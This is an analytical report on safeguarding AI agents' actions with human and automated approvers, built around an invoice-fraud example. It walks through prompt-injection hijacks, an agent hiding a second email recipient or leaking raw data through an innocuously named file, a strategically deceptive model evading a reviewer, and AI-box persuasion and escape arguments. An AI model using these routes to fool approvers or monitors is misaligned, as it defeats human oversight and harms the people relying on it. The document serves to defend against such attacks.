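An agent and its approver may share blind spots, as may two signers that run the same model. By default, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same company as the agent. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the fallback can be the same model that runs the agent.

The study of 1,053 testers can't show how often Claude and the classifier make the same mistake, because the researchers inserted the dangerous commands instead of letting Claude choose them. The 52 real cases are more relevant because an agent chose each action. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of judging real cases, which depend on what the user meant.

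Defenders of automated approval reply that two similar models can still check each other if they receive different information. Anthropic tested this by varying the input to its classifier. The classifier did worse on cases of overreach when its input included the agent's messages and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic's engineers settled on giving it the user's messages and the tool calls.

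A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides only limited evidence about AI approvers. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But the latest Claude models gave in to only 0.09% of attempts on average without any approver, so nearly all the resistance came from the agents themselves. The approver mattered more for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no review.

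Withholding information also has a drawback, as the €8,000 invoice shows. Suppose an approver built like Claude Code's checks the firm's payments. It would receive the manager's instruction to pay this month's bills and the agent's order with the new account number, but not the supplier's letter. The approver therefore couldn't be deceived by the letter, but it also couldn't tell whether the number came from the letter or an old contract, or whether the agent had made it up. An approver built like Codex's could read the letter and might notice something odd about it, or might believe it.

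The firm could avoid this by giving the approver facts from a source that neither the agent nor the letter's author controls, such as the date of the last change to the account and the result of the bank's check of the holder's name. Claude Code has a feature for attaching such facts as a note to the result of a tool call, so that the classifier receives the note but not the result.

Claude and its classifier both read CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can alter that file can influence both models. Anthropic closed a similar gap by making the classifier ignore its own settings when they come from files in the project folder, because someone else's code could put them there.

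Different inputs also don't help when an action looks harmless on its own. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

The firm's safest use of an automated approver is to clear routine bills that have already passed the fixed limits. The firm should keep the fixed rule that holds payments to changed accounts until the finance manager reviews them. If the approver decided which payments were unusual enough for her to see, a thief who deceived it could get the €8,000 without deceiving her.

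## The case that no separate signer is enough

A manager with a phone, a group of signers, a policy engine and an automated approver all have to judge an agent's request from information that comes largely from the agent. Sceptics think a capable enough agent can exploit this, whoever the signer is. Their argument predates today's agents and comes from a debate about whether people could safely keep an AI more intelligent than themselves "in a box", meaning a sealed computer whose only link to the world is a text conversation with a human gatekeeper. The gatekeeper is a signer who has only one action to authorize, letting the AI out.

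The argument has four premises:

1. A signer has to take in information about a request in order to judge it.
2. The agent supplies or shapes much of that information.
3. The agent understands people and computer systems better than the signer does, well enough to obtain a signature or to act without one.
4. The agent pursues something that the signer would refuse if she understood it.

If all four are true, the sceptics say, the agent will sooner or later get what it is after.

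### How little a signer can take in

An agent can't mislead a signer who learns nothing from it, but the signer can't get any work out of it either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if developers buried the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, the AI would be "safe, but useless".

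Some philosophers have considered the less drastic option of running the AI inside a simulated world and watching it from outside. The AI then can't act on our world directly, but if it knows about the people watching, it can behave in whatever way makes them likely to release it. The designers would therefore also have to keep information out, including anything about human psychology and any hint that someone designed the simulated world. A language model can't meet this condition because it learns from human writing.

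In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an "Oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions. They think it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, since people act on the answers.

So any useful signer takes in some information, and how much of it the agent controls depends on the job. The finance manager can check the €8,000 payment against sources that the agent doesn't control. But if the agent had designed a new drug, nearly everything known about the molecule might come from the agent.

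### The AI-box games

In 2002, people kept telling Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay a small sum if the gatekeeper didn't release him.

Nathan Russell played in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and gave up playing.

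Justin Corwin also played the AI in the AI box experiment, 26 times. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he and Yudkowsky both won often but not always. A player called Tuxedage reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another player describes giving in.

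Yudkowsky never published his conversations because, he explained on a mailing list, readers would say that they wouldn't have been convinced. That is a fair prediction, but the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether his arguments would work on a real signer. His accounts of the stakes also differ. Under the 2002 rules, he pays the gatekeeper if he loses, while in the bet described in the book's supplement, the gatekeeper risks $20 and he risks nothing.

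The games do refute the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse can't be talked out of it. Yudkowsky wrote in July 2002 that this was their purpose, and a couple of wins are enough for it. They can't show how often gatekeepers give in, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers were a random sample, which they weren't. The first two gatekeepers had argued that boxing would work, while the later three were mostly curious and had far more money at stake. Nobody can tell which of these differences mattered, if either did.

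The rules also make the game unlike a real approval. In some ways they favour the gatekeeper, who may refuse for no reason. The AI player may not offer real bribes or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. But the AI player decides the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and the gatekeeper has to accept that it works. The game therefore assumes that the agent controls all the evidence, whereas a finance manager in a real approval may be able to check a request by phoning the supplier.

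Each game also has only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends during it. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee but said he didn't have time and left it to others. His games are therefore no evidence about an account that needs three of five signatures.

### Superior ability and hostile aims

Sceptics argue that if a person can sometimes win these games by typing for two hours, an AI that understood people much better should win more often. This is plausible, but the games don't show how quickly persuasion improves with ability, or whether some signers would resist any argument. Experiments now measure persuasion directly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models out-persuaded paid human persuaders, though compliance fell once the models' unreliability became apparent.

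To persuade the signer, the agent only has to know more than she does about this request. The firm's agent, unlike the finance manager, has read every invoice of the past five years. It doesn't have to persuade her at all if it can find an unguarded route to the money.

However, an agent's superior knowledge is harmless if it pursues what the signer wants, so the argument applies with full force only to an agent that is much more capable than she is and keeps pursuing its own aim against her wishes. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that such a large gap in capability, which it compares to medieval knights facing nuclear weapons, is far from certain. It also notes that the humans won some of the AI-box games, but concedes that this isn't robust enough to rely on.

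### Consent without control

A signer can lose control even if nobody deceives her. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to use its advice to build technology that no human could have invented. To do so, she almost has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, which they say in effect makes her the AI's arms and legs. They consider this point more general than the claim that a clever AI could manipulate a gatekeeper.

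The same thing could happen at the firm. Suppose the agent proposes to replace the payment software with 40,000 lines of new code. The finance manager's phone correctly displays a description of the change and the code's digest, she approves the change with her fingerprint, and exactly that code goes into use. She would have approved it just as readily if the code had contained a hidden way to pay a thief.

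What her signature is worth can be written as a formula. By Bayes' rule,

*odds of harm after approval* = *odds of harm before* × P(*approves* | *harmful*) / P(*approves* | *harmless*).

A signature reduces the risk only as far as the signer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, however secure her device is. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful. If she can't tell which ones and approves 95% of all requests, 1% of the requests she approves will still be harmful. If she approves 95% of the harmless requests but only 20% of the harmful ones, that share falls to about 0.2%.

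This argument is strong for new software, drugs and machines, but weak for ordinary payments. The finance manager knows what happens if she pays €8,000 to the wrong account. She only needs to find out whether the supplier really changed banks, which she can probably do in an afternoon.

### When refusing is expensive

A signer who understands a request may still approve it because refusing would cost too much. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the new account belongs to a thief, which makes the expected loss from approving €160. If a day's delay costs the firm €50, she should wait and investigate. If a delay means the supplier will stop a delivery tomorrow, at a cost of €2,000, paying now looks sensible. But the agent may be able to influence the cost of delay by submitting the invoice at five o'clock on the day it is due.

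A more capable AI could give the gatekeeper much stronger reasons not to refuse. The Alignment Forum's list of ways an AI could get out of the box includes claims that only the AI can prevent a catastrophe, or that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. The AI might also predict a disaster and, once it happens, tell the gatekeeper that releasing the AI would have prevented the deaths. Some of these claims could be true, which would make refusing even harder.

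Yudkowsky and Soares think commercial pressure has much the same effect on whole companies. An AI that can read email and use the web earns more than one that can't, and a company that keeps its AI tightly constrained may lose to a more reckless competitor. They find the old debate about gatekeepers "rather quaint" because, in their view, companies have already connected their AIs to the internet with little resistance.

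Competition weakens a signer only if competitors can do without one. If a law or a bank's rule requires the same signature from every firm, no firm can gain an advantage by skipping it. But refusing to sign still has other drawbacks, and firms can still press their own managers to sign faster.

### Demanding a proof

One reply to the sceptics is that a signer doesn't have to trust anything the agent tells her. She can demand a mathematical proof that the action meets a stated condition and have a simple program check it. Even when a proof takes great ability to find, checking it is routine, so a weak checker can verify a much more capable agent's claims.

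In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that guardrails that only try to prevent harm aren't enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm should be physically impossible however smart the adversary is. *Provably safe systems* (2023), his paper with Steve Omohundro, describes applying this principle throughout the economy. DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and data-centre chips would not run AI programs that lacked a safety certificate.

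Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* proposes probabilistic methods for checking AI systems that may be far more capable than their checkers. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover randomly chosen questions. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving all 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

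*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more immediate version, called proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a condition φ that a computer can always evaluate. The AI receives signed inputs *x* and returns an answer *y* with a proof that φ(*x*, *y*) = 1, which an independent program checks. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof, time and checker version in a log that nobody can rewrite, so an auditor can later establish what the user relied on. Avni and colleagues built examples for computing tax, checking that a self-driving car complies with its rules, and making recommendations transparent.

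The checker might contain a mistake that a clever agent could exploit. A firm can reduce this risk by running several checkers written by different people. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has had a public benchmark of independent checkers since April 2026.

Proof would help most with the 40,000 lines of code. The manager can't read them, but the agent could prove that the new software never pays an account without a valid signature. The manager would then control that part of the software's behaviour without understanding the rest. The proof would cover only the conditions someone had written down, so the software could still send the firm's customer list to a stranger if no condition mentioned customer lists. This problem is much worse for Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine, which needs a precise statement of what makes a molecule safe for people.

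Proof also helps little with the €8,000 invoice. The agent could prove that the amount matches the order and that the account number matches the supplier's letter, but not that the supplier wrote the letter. Avni and colleagues say their method doesn't cover the authenticity of inputs, the correctness of the condition or free-form prose. If the supplier had given the firm a public key years ago and signed the letter with the matching private key, the checker could verify the signature too. Few suppliers do this, and a thief might have stolen the private key.

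### Refusing by default and narrowing the request

A signer can also simply refuse unless she has a good reason to approve. A gatekeeper in the AI-box game could have typed "no" for two hours and won. For a signer who has to approve some requests, though, there must be evidence that would change her mind, and the agent can try to produce that evidence whether or not the request is safe. It can also keep trying. If each harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

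1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The manager can limit this by treating a refusal as final until she learns something new from a source the agent doesn't control, and by suspending the agent after a few refusals.

She can also restrict what the agent may send her. Suppose it can only pick one of 500 unpaid invoices, and the firm's software fills in the payee and amount from records the agent can't edit. The agent's choice then carries about nine bits of information, since 2⁹ = 512. That is too little for a persuasive explanation, although the agent can still choose a bad moment or pay suppliers in a harmful order.

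A form this narrow works because the firm already knows what a normal payment looks like. The form has no place for the new bank account, so that request would still go to the manager. The form would be useless for an AI whose job is to invent something, such as a drug. A drug design can be dangerous to make even if it is only a short string of symbols with no argument attached.

### What the sceptics conclude

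Few sceptics would remove the signer. Even the philosophical case against the simulated world includes the concession that it would probably be safer than giving an early AI a body, because people could observe the AI for a while before it controlled anything. A gate can similarly give people time to notice a problem and limit the damage before they do. But sceptics don't expect the gate to hold indefinitely against an agent that is more capable than the signers and wants something they don't. They think safety then depends on the agent's aims. Yudkowsky and Soares write that building an AI that wants good outcomes could work in principle, but that getting good outcomes from a boxed AI that doesn't want them probably can't.

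The claim that letting an AI affect the world means losing the safety is too strong. If the firm's agent can pay only known accounts, up to €500 a day, it can't misdirect more than that however intelligent it is, provided the limit holds and the account records are sound. This bound holds whatever anyone believes about the agent's aims, but only as long as the firm wants nothing more from the agent than small payments to known suppliers. Each time the firm raises the limit or lets the agent change the records, its safety depends more on the agent's aims and on a person's ability to judge what the agent proposes.

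## Does the signer see what will be carried out?

A person can judge an agent's proposal only if what she reads matches what will happen when she approves it. A valid signature proves only that somebody used a certain key on certain data. The key's holder may have read a description of something else, or a string of characters that meant nothing to her. Security engineers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues point out that it fails when someone who gains from a mismatch controls the display, and an agent usually controls the chat window or terminal where it asks for approval.

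In February 2025, three executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Their approval gave thieves control of an account, and the thieves took about $1.5 billion from it. This is the best-known failure of this kind, though it involved no AI agent.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, held as much as $20 billion for its customers. It kept a large reserve of ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and topped up an online wallet from it. The cold wallet used Safe's multisig software and required three signatures for every transfer.

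Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, says that on the evening of 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve one of these transfers. Zhou, at home in Singapore, followed a link from Safe and signed. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called and told him, "All of the ethereum is gone." The thieves worked for North Korea, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

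The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the web page where customers review and approve transfers. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the page worked normally until one of Bybit's signers came to approve a transfer from the cold wallet. It then displayed the expected transfer but sent a different order to the signer's hardware wallet. That order replaced the program governing the account with one the thieves had written. The order itself moved no money, but the thieves then used the new program to empty the account.

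According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou later said that he was the last to sign and that everyone had seen the correct address on the page. The hardware wallets had received the real order, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers approved it without verifying the full details on the device.

Checking might not have saved them. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and false orders as a wallet might have displayed them. Both were mostly long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was a single digit for the type of operation, and Bybit had approved a legitimate operation of the same type as the false one in January. Some hardware wallets couldn't have displayed that much detail.

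### Which safeguards worked

The account received the three signatures it required and carried out exactly the order that the three wallets had signed. The thieves didn't need to steal a private key or forge a signature.

The approval process depended on Safe's page and the hardware wallets showing the same order, but they showed different ones. All three signers relied on the page, so a single alteration deceived them all, regardless of how many signatures the account required. The wallets' screens were supposed to provide an independent check, but that check works only if the signers can read the screens and actually read them.

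Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for unusual patterns in transactions, and that a transaction obtained by deceiving the right people can look normal.

A simple program could have caught the mismatch after the first signature. Safe's server held a description of the transfer and a signature that didn't match it, and passed both on to the next signer. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe has since added a check that rejects such a pair. They also argue that Bybit's account could do far more than Bybit needed. If the account could only transfer funds, the wallets could have displayed the transaction in plain words, and the account would have had no function for replacing its own program.

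*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends that signers reconstruct the order on a separate computer and compare its digest, byte by byte, with the one on the wallet. It also suggests a delay before funds can move. The comparison would have exposed the false order, but it requires people who approve routine transfers to be equally careful every time. A delay or a simpler account depends less on anyone's attention.

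### Seven properties of an approval

In an October 2026 paper on agents' approvals, Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval should have. Each prevents a different failure with the €8,000 payment.

| Property | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval | The agent approves the payment itself |
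| Effect binding | Only the action that the signer approved can run | The agent changes the account number after approval |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works at most once | The agent uses one approval to pay €8,000 twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software builds the display from the action itself, and different actions look different | The display shows the old account number while the money goes to the new one |
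| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the signer's public key can verify what her key signed | The firm's own log is the only evidence of the approval |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the signer agreed to | Permission to pay one supplier extends to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't obtain approval by sheer number of requests | The manager approves the thirtieth request to get rid of it |

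Bybit's account had effect binding (it carried out only what was signed), but the approval process lacked trusted rendering (a reliable display of what was being signed). As a result, the account carried out a transaction that the signers had not meant to approve.

The group's reference design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), is meant to provide all seven. It runs on a gateway that the agent can't log in to. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway first rewrites the request in a standard form, Δ, which lists the tool, every argument and every recipient. A given Δ can be written in only one way, so the same action always produces the same digest, *h* = H(Δ). Δ doesn't include the agent's explanation.

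The gateway builds an approval card from Δ and shows it on the manager's phone. If she approves, the phone signs

*c* = H(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*),

where *id* identifies this approval, *n* is a random number that the gateway uses once, and *g* is the digest of any standing permission she grants at the same time. (The formula leaves out a fixed label that marks the message as an approval.) The gateway then marks the approval as used and executes the Δ it stored at the start. If the agent has meanwhile sent different details, the gateway refuses.

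A trusted card also has to be readable. ASU's card names all the recipients in its title, shows invisible characters and flags the first payment to any payee. It puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box, with a label warning that it may be false.

Kodathala and colleagues used a proof checker to verify the design's main guarantees. Some of these rest on up to three assumptions: that the signer decides from the card rather than the agent's explanation, that nobody else can enrol a key in her name before she does, and that the page on her phone shows the action the phone is signing. When they removed any one of these assumptions, the checker found an attack.

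The assumption about the page failed at Bybit. A phone's passkey signs without displaying what it signs, so thieves who altered the gateway's page could show the manager one payment and get her signature for another. ASU prevents the agent from controlling the display, but it doesn't prevent someone who has taken over the gateway from doing so. A hardware wallet that showed the payee and amount in plain words would give her a second chance to notice the switch.

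### How existing software compares

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten *runtimes*, the software that runs an agent and pauses it for approval. They could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only what the approver had seen, one did so with an exception, and four allowed the action to change after approval. Five mechanisms let an approval take effect twice if someone restored an earlier state of the agent's run. None of the runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

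The audit covers the mechanisms as their developers document them. A company that builds on one can add its own protections, and usually has to, because the runtimes leave the card's design to whoever installs them.

The basic approval form in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, displays whatever text the tool's operator supplies, so the user may not see what will be carried out. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The protocol's specification already tells developers to handle sensitive requests another way.

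### The EU's rule on amount and payee

EU payment law had a similar requirement before AI agents could pay bills. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties a payment code to the amount and payee when a bank requires strong authentication for an online payment. The bank may accept the code only once, and it must also protect the authenticity of the information that the payer sees.

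The regulation doesn't require a separate device. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's own device, because the rule leaves the technical method open.

The rule is looser for a batch of payments. If the finance manager approves forty bills at once, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees, but the regulation doesn't say it must be specific to the amount each payee receives. A code that met only this minimum would still be valid if the agent moved €1,000 from one supplier in the batch to another. A stricter system, such as ASU, would sign the whole list, including each amount.

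Banks may also skip strong authentication for payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total, and for payments to anyone on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Changing that list does require authentication, which is a good precedent for the firm's supplier records. Banks may also skip it for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider at least as secure, so the rule may not require a code for the firm's €8,000 payment.

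Even when it does, the code doesn't prove that the account belongs to the supplier. Mondaq reports that a planned EU regulation would extend the checks that compare a payee's name with the account number before a transfer. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect that banks will have to comply in the first half of 2028.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping by AI agents. Google, which developed AP2, announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to that industry association. Google released version 0.2 the same day, 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land.

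AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "trusted surface" to show the user what she is approving. This surface must run on ordinary software, not on a language model. After an agent fills a shopping basket, the merchant signs the resulting order, the trusted surface shows it to the user, and she signs two *mandates*. The checkout mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant, and the payment mandate authorizes payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both are tied to the digest of the merchant's signed order, so the agent can't use her approval for a different basket.

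The protocol also allows purchases when the user isn't there. She signs an "open" mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy, and the agent later signs the actual purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within her limits. She knowingly gives up seeing what will be carried out, so her protection depends on how well the limits are set. The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent to use one for several purchases.

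Someone other than the agent still has to enforce the agent's rules. When Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2 of AP2, two payments, each below the budget, both passed unless the company using AP2 tracked what the agent had already spent. All their attempts to alter a signed purchase failed. AP2's sample approval card was weaker because it displays a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers a separate identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

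### What a signed record proves

If a purchase leads to a dispute, AP2 lets the parties combine the mandates with signed receipts. Once verified, these records prove only what the user's key signed, so the specification goes too far in treating them as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". Bybit's signatures would have passed the same kind of check.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a receipt containing the full action, every approver's signature, the exact version of the policy that required approval, and a number that can be used to authorize only one action. The receipt also includes proof that it was in the approval log when the log's operator signed a summary of the log. An auditor can verify all this without access to the firm's systems. The document is a draft, not an adopted standard, and Schrock works for the company EMILIA Protocol.

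Such a receipt ties the approval to a key, but whoever maintains the directory of approvers decides whose name goes with that key. An auditor working offline can't tell whether someone has since revoked the key. Schrock also notes that "cryptography cannot prove the rendering was faithful," so the receipt doesn't prove that the signer saw an accurate display of what they signed.

Schrock argues that the receipt at least makes a false display detectable later, since it contains exactly what the approver signed. But an investigator also needs to know what was on the screen. The signatures didn't record that, so Rivas and colleagues had to work it out from the altered program behind Safe's page.

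The draft requires the approval software to build its description from the same data it signs, to make a false display less likely. For important actions, the signature should also cover the display template. For the largest ones, a second screen under someone else's control should show the main details. The firm's bank could do this by sending the amount and account number straight to the finance manager's phone, whatever the firm's own approval page displays.

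### Testing the card without people

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much binding and trusted rendering help. The approvers were AI models or simple programs with assumed error rates, not people, so the results don't show how often people catch an attack.

Binding approvals to actions worked as expected. In four kinds of attack, the agent waited for approval and then changed the action or reused the approval. All four succeeded every time against approvals that weren't bound to an action, and none succeeded against ASU.

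Trusted rendering matters when the agent lies about an action before it is approved. To test this, the group combined ordinary tasks from AgentDojo with malicious instructions into 609 pairs. The agent requested the malicious action while claiming to do what the user had asked. One simulated approver compared whatever it saw with the user's task, and another believed the agent's explanation whenever there was one.

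| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded if it compared | Attacks that succeeded if it believed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card written by the agent | 54% | 54% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

The fall from 54% to 3% shows that the trusted card contained the information needed to stop these attacks, but not that a manager would use it. The comparing program already had the exact contents of the correct card, so Kodathala and colleagues treat its performance as an upper bound. The remaining 3% were actions, such as fetching a web page, that the policy allowed without anyone's approval.

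For the approver that believed the agent, the trusted card made no difference until the group removed the agent's explanation. This is a good reason to leave the explanation out or show it only after the signer has read the card. But leaving it out also stops an honest agent from telling her why it needs something unusual.

The bottom row of the table resembles the EU rule. Showing only the payee and amount is nearly enough for payments, and let through 1% of attacks on the banking tasks when the approver compared. It works less well for emails, where the harm may be in the text or an extra recipient. A third simulated approver, which overlooked some differences, let through 20% of attacks with the short display and 6% with the full card when the agent described its actions truthfully.

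### Fifteen AI models as approvers

Some products already use an AI model as the approver, so the group tested 15 models from nine companies in that role, using a set of 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Each model received the user's original instruction and either the agent's description or the trusted card.

All 15 models did better with the card, and together they caught 98% of the attacks from it, compared with 30% from the agent's description. In one example, the user had asked for an email to one person and the agent added a hidden second recipient. Every model approved the email based on the agent's description and refused it when the card listed both recipients. Removing the agent's explanation from the card made almost no difference, so these models seem to have relied on the card's trusted details, unlike the program that accepted the agent's account.

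The models also refused 16% of harmless requests on the trusted card, compared with none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material, which used dummy text in place of real messages. The card displayed the dummy text, so the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report the user wanted. The models gave that reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

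The models did worst, at 88%, when the agent replaced a correct detail with a plausible one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The €8,000 invoice is even harder because the finance manager only told the agent to pay this month's bills, while the approver in the tests could compare the card with a specific request. The card can accurately show the new account number without contradicting her instruction. It would help her more if the gateway added the old account number and the date of the change from records that the agent can't edit.

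### Why a second device made no difference

ASU's phone brought no measurable gain over a trustworthy card on the agent's own computer. The two gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and simulated approver. The other three differed because only the phone version had an "allow similar" button. The button raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70% against a careless approver, because a single approval also covered later actions.

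These experiments could not show whether the phone adds protection, because the attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's screen. The card on the computer was therefore always accurate, which it might not be if the agent had taken over the whole machine. The phone also produces a signature that an outsider can check, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

### Why repeated requests still succeed

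The agent can ask again even if the card is accurate. ASU allows one waiting card per session and six requests a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. Without these limits, an agent that kept sending harmful requests always got at least one approved by the simulated approver that overlooked some differences. The limits reduced its success rate to between 45% and 60% of trials.

One of the error rates the group assumed is that the approver overlooks a wrong payee 20% of the time. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 49% for three cards and 99.9% for thirty.

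The limits reduce the number of chances but don't change the odds on each card. Locking the agent out after a single refusal would lower the figure to 20%, but then one mistaken refusal of a harmless bill would stop all the agent's payments until someone let it back in.

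## Can the signer be misled, persuaded or worn down?

Even if the finance manager's phone correctly shows the €8,000 payment and the supplier's new account number, she might still approve a theft. She might tap "approve" without reading because this is the fortieth request of the afternoon. She might read the request carefully but believe something false, such as that the supplier wrote the letter. Or she might have doubts at first but sign because the agent has argued her out of them or made refusing unpleasant.

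These failures need different remedies. A shorter queue gives the signer more time to read but doesn't expose a forged letter. Better evidence is little help to a manager who already suspects fraud but fears being blamed for a late payment.

### Approving without looking

A high approval rate can mean that people have stopped looking or that they have learned the agent is usually right. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments, and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper attributes this mainly to habit, arguing that people with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That inference is shaky because it is also sensible to spend less time checking an agent with a good record, and the paper concedes that it can't rule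 this out. The distinction may not matter much for a signer, because a year of correct invoices makes it easier to get a fraudulent one approved whether the manager has become careless or reasonably confident.

Deadlines can have the same effect as habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving requests because they are tired and under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping within the limit. People in that position may conclude that refusing takes effort and achieves nothing.

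Some approval prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

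### A permitted step that completes a forbidden workflow

A signer who reads a request carefully can still miss the danger if it lies in what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the filename is unremarkable, but sending the file would disclose the raw rows that the user's instruction excluded.

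The group's remedy is a program that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent reads files *z₁* to *zₖ* and writes a new file *z′*, the program records the new file's ancestry, *L*, so that

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*).

The file report.csv therefore counts as a descendant of the raw rows, regardless of its name. The approval screen quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and states that approving it would send the auditor an attachment derived from raw invoice rows. The screen links this statement to the recorded events that support it, and the reviewer judges whether the action breaks the instruction.

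Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers they recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
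| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for this is weak. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among reviewers with the consequence statement than among reviewers with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on several linked steps, each group approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. One sentence may be too short to explain how such steps lead to harm.

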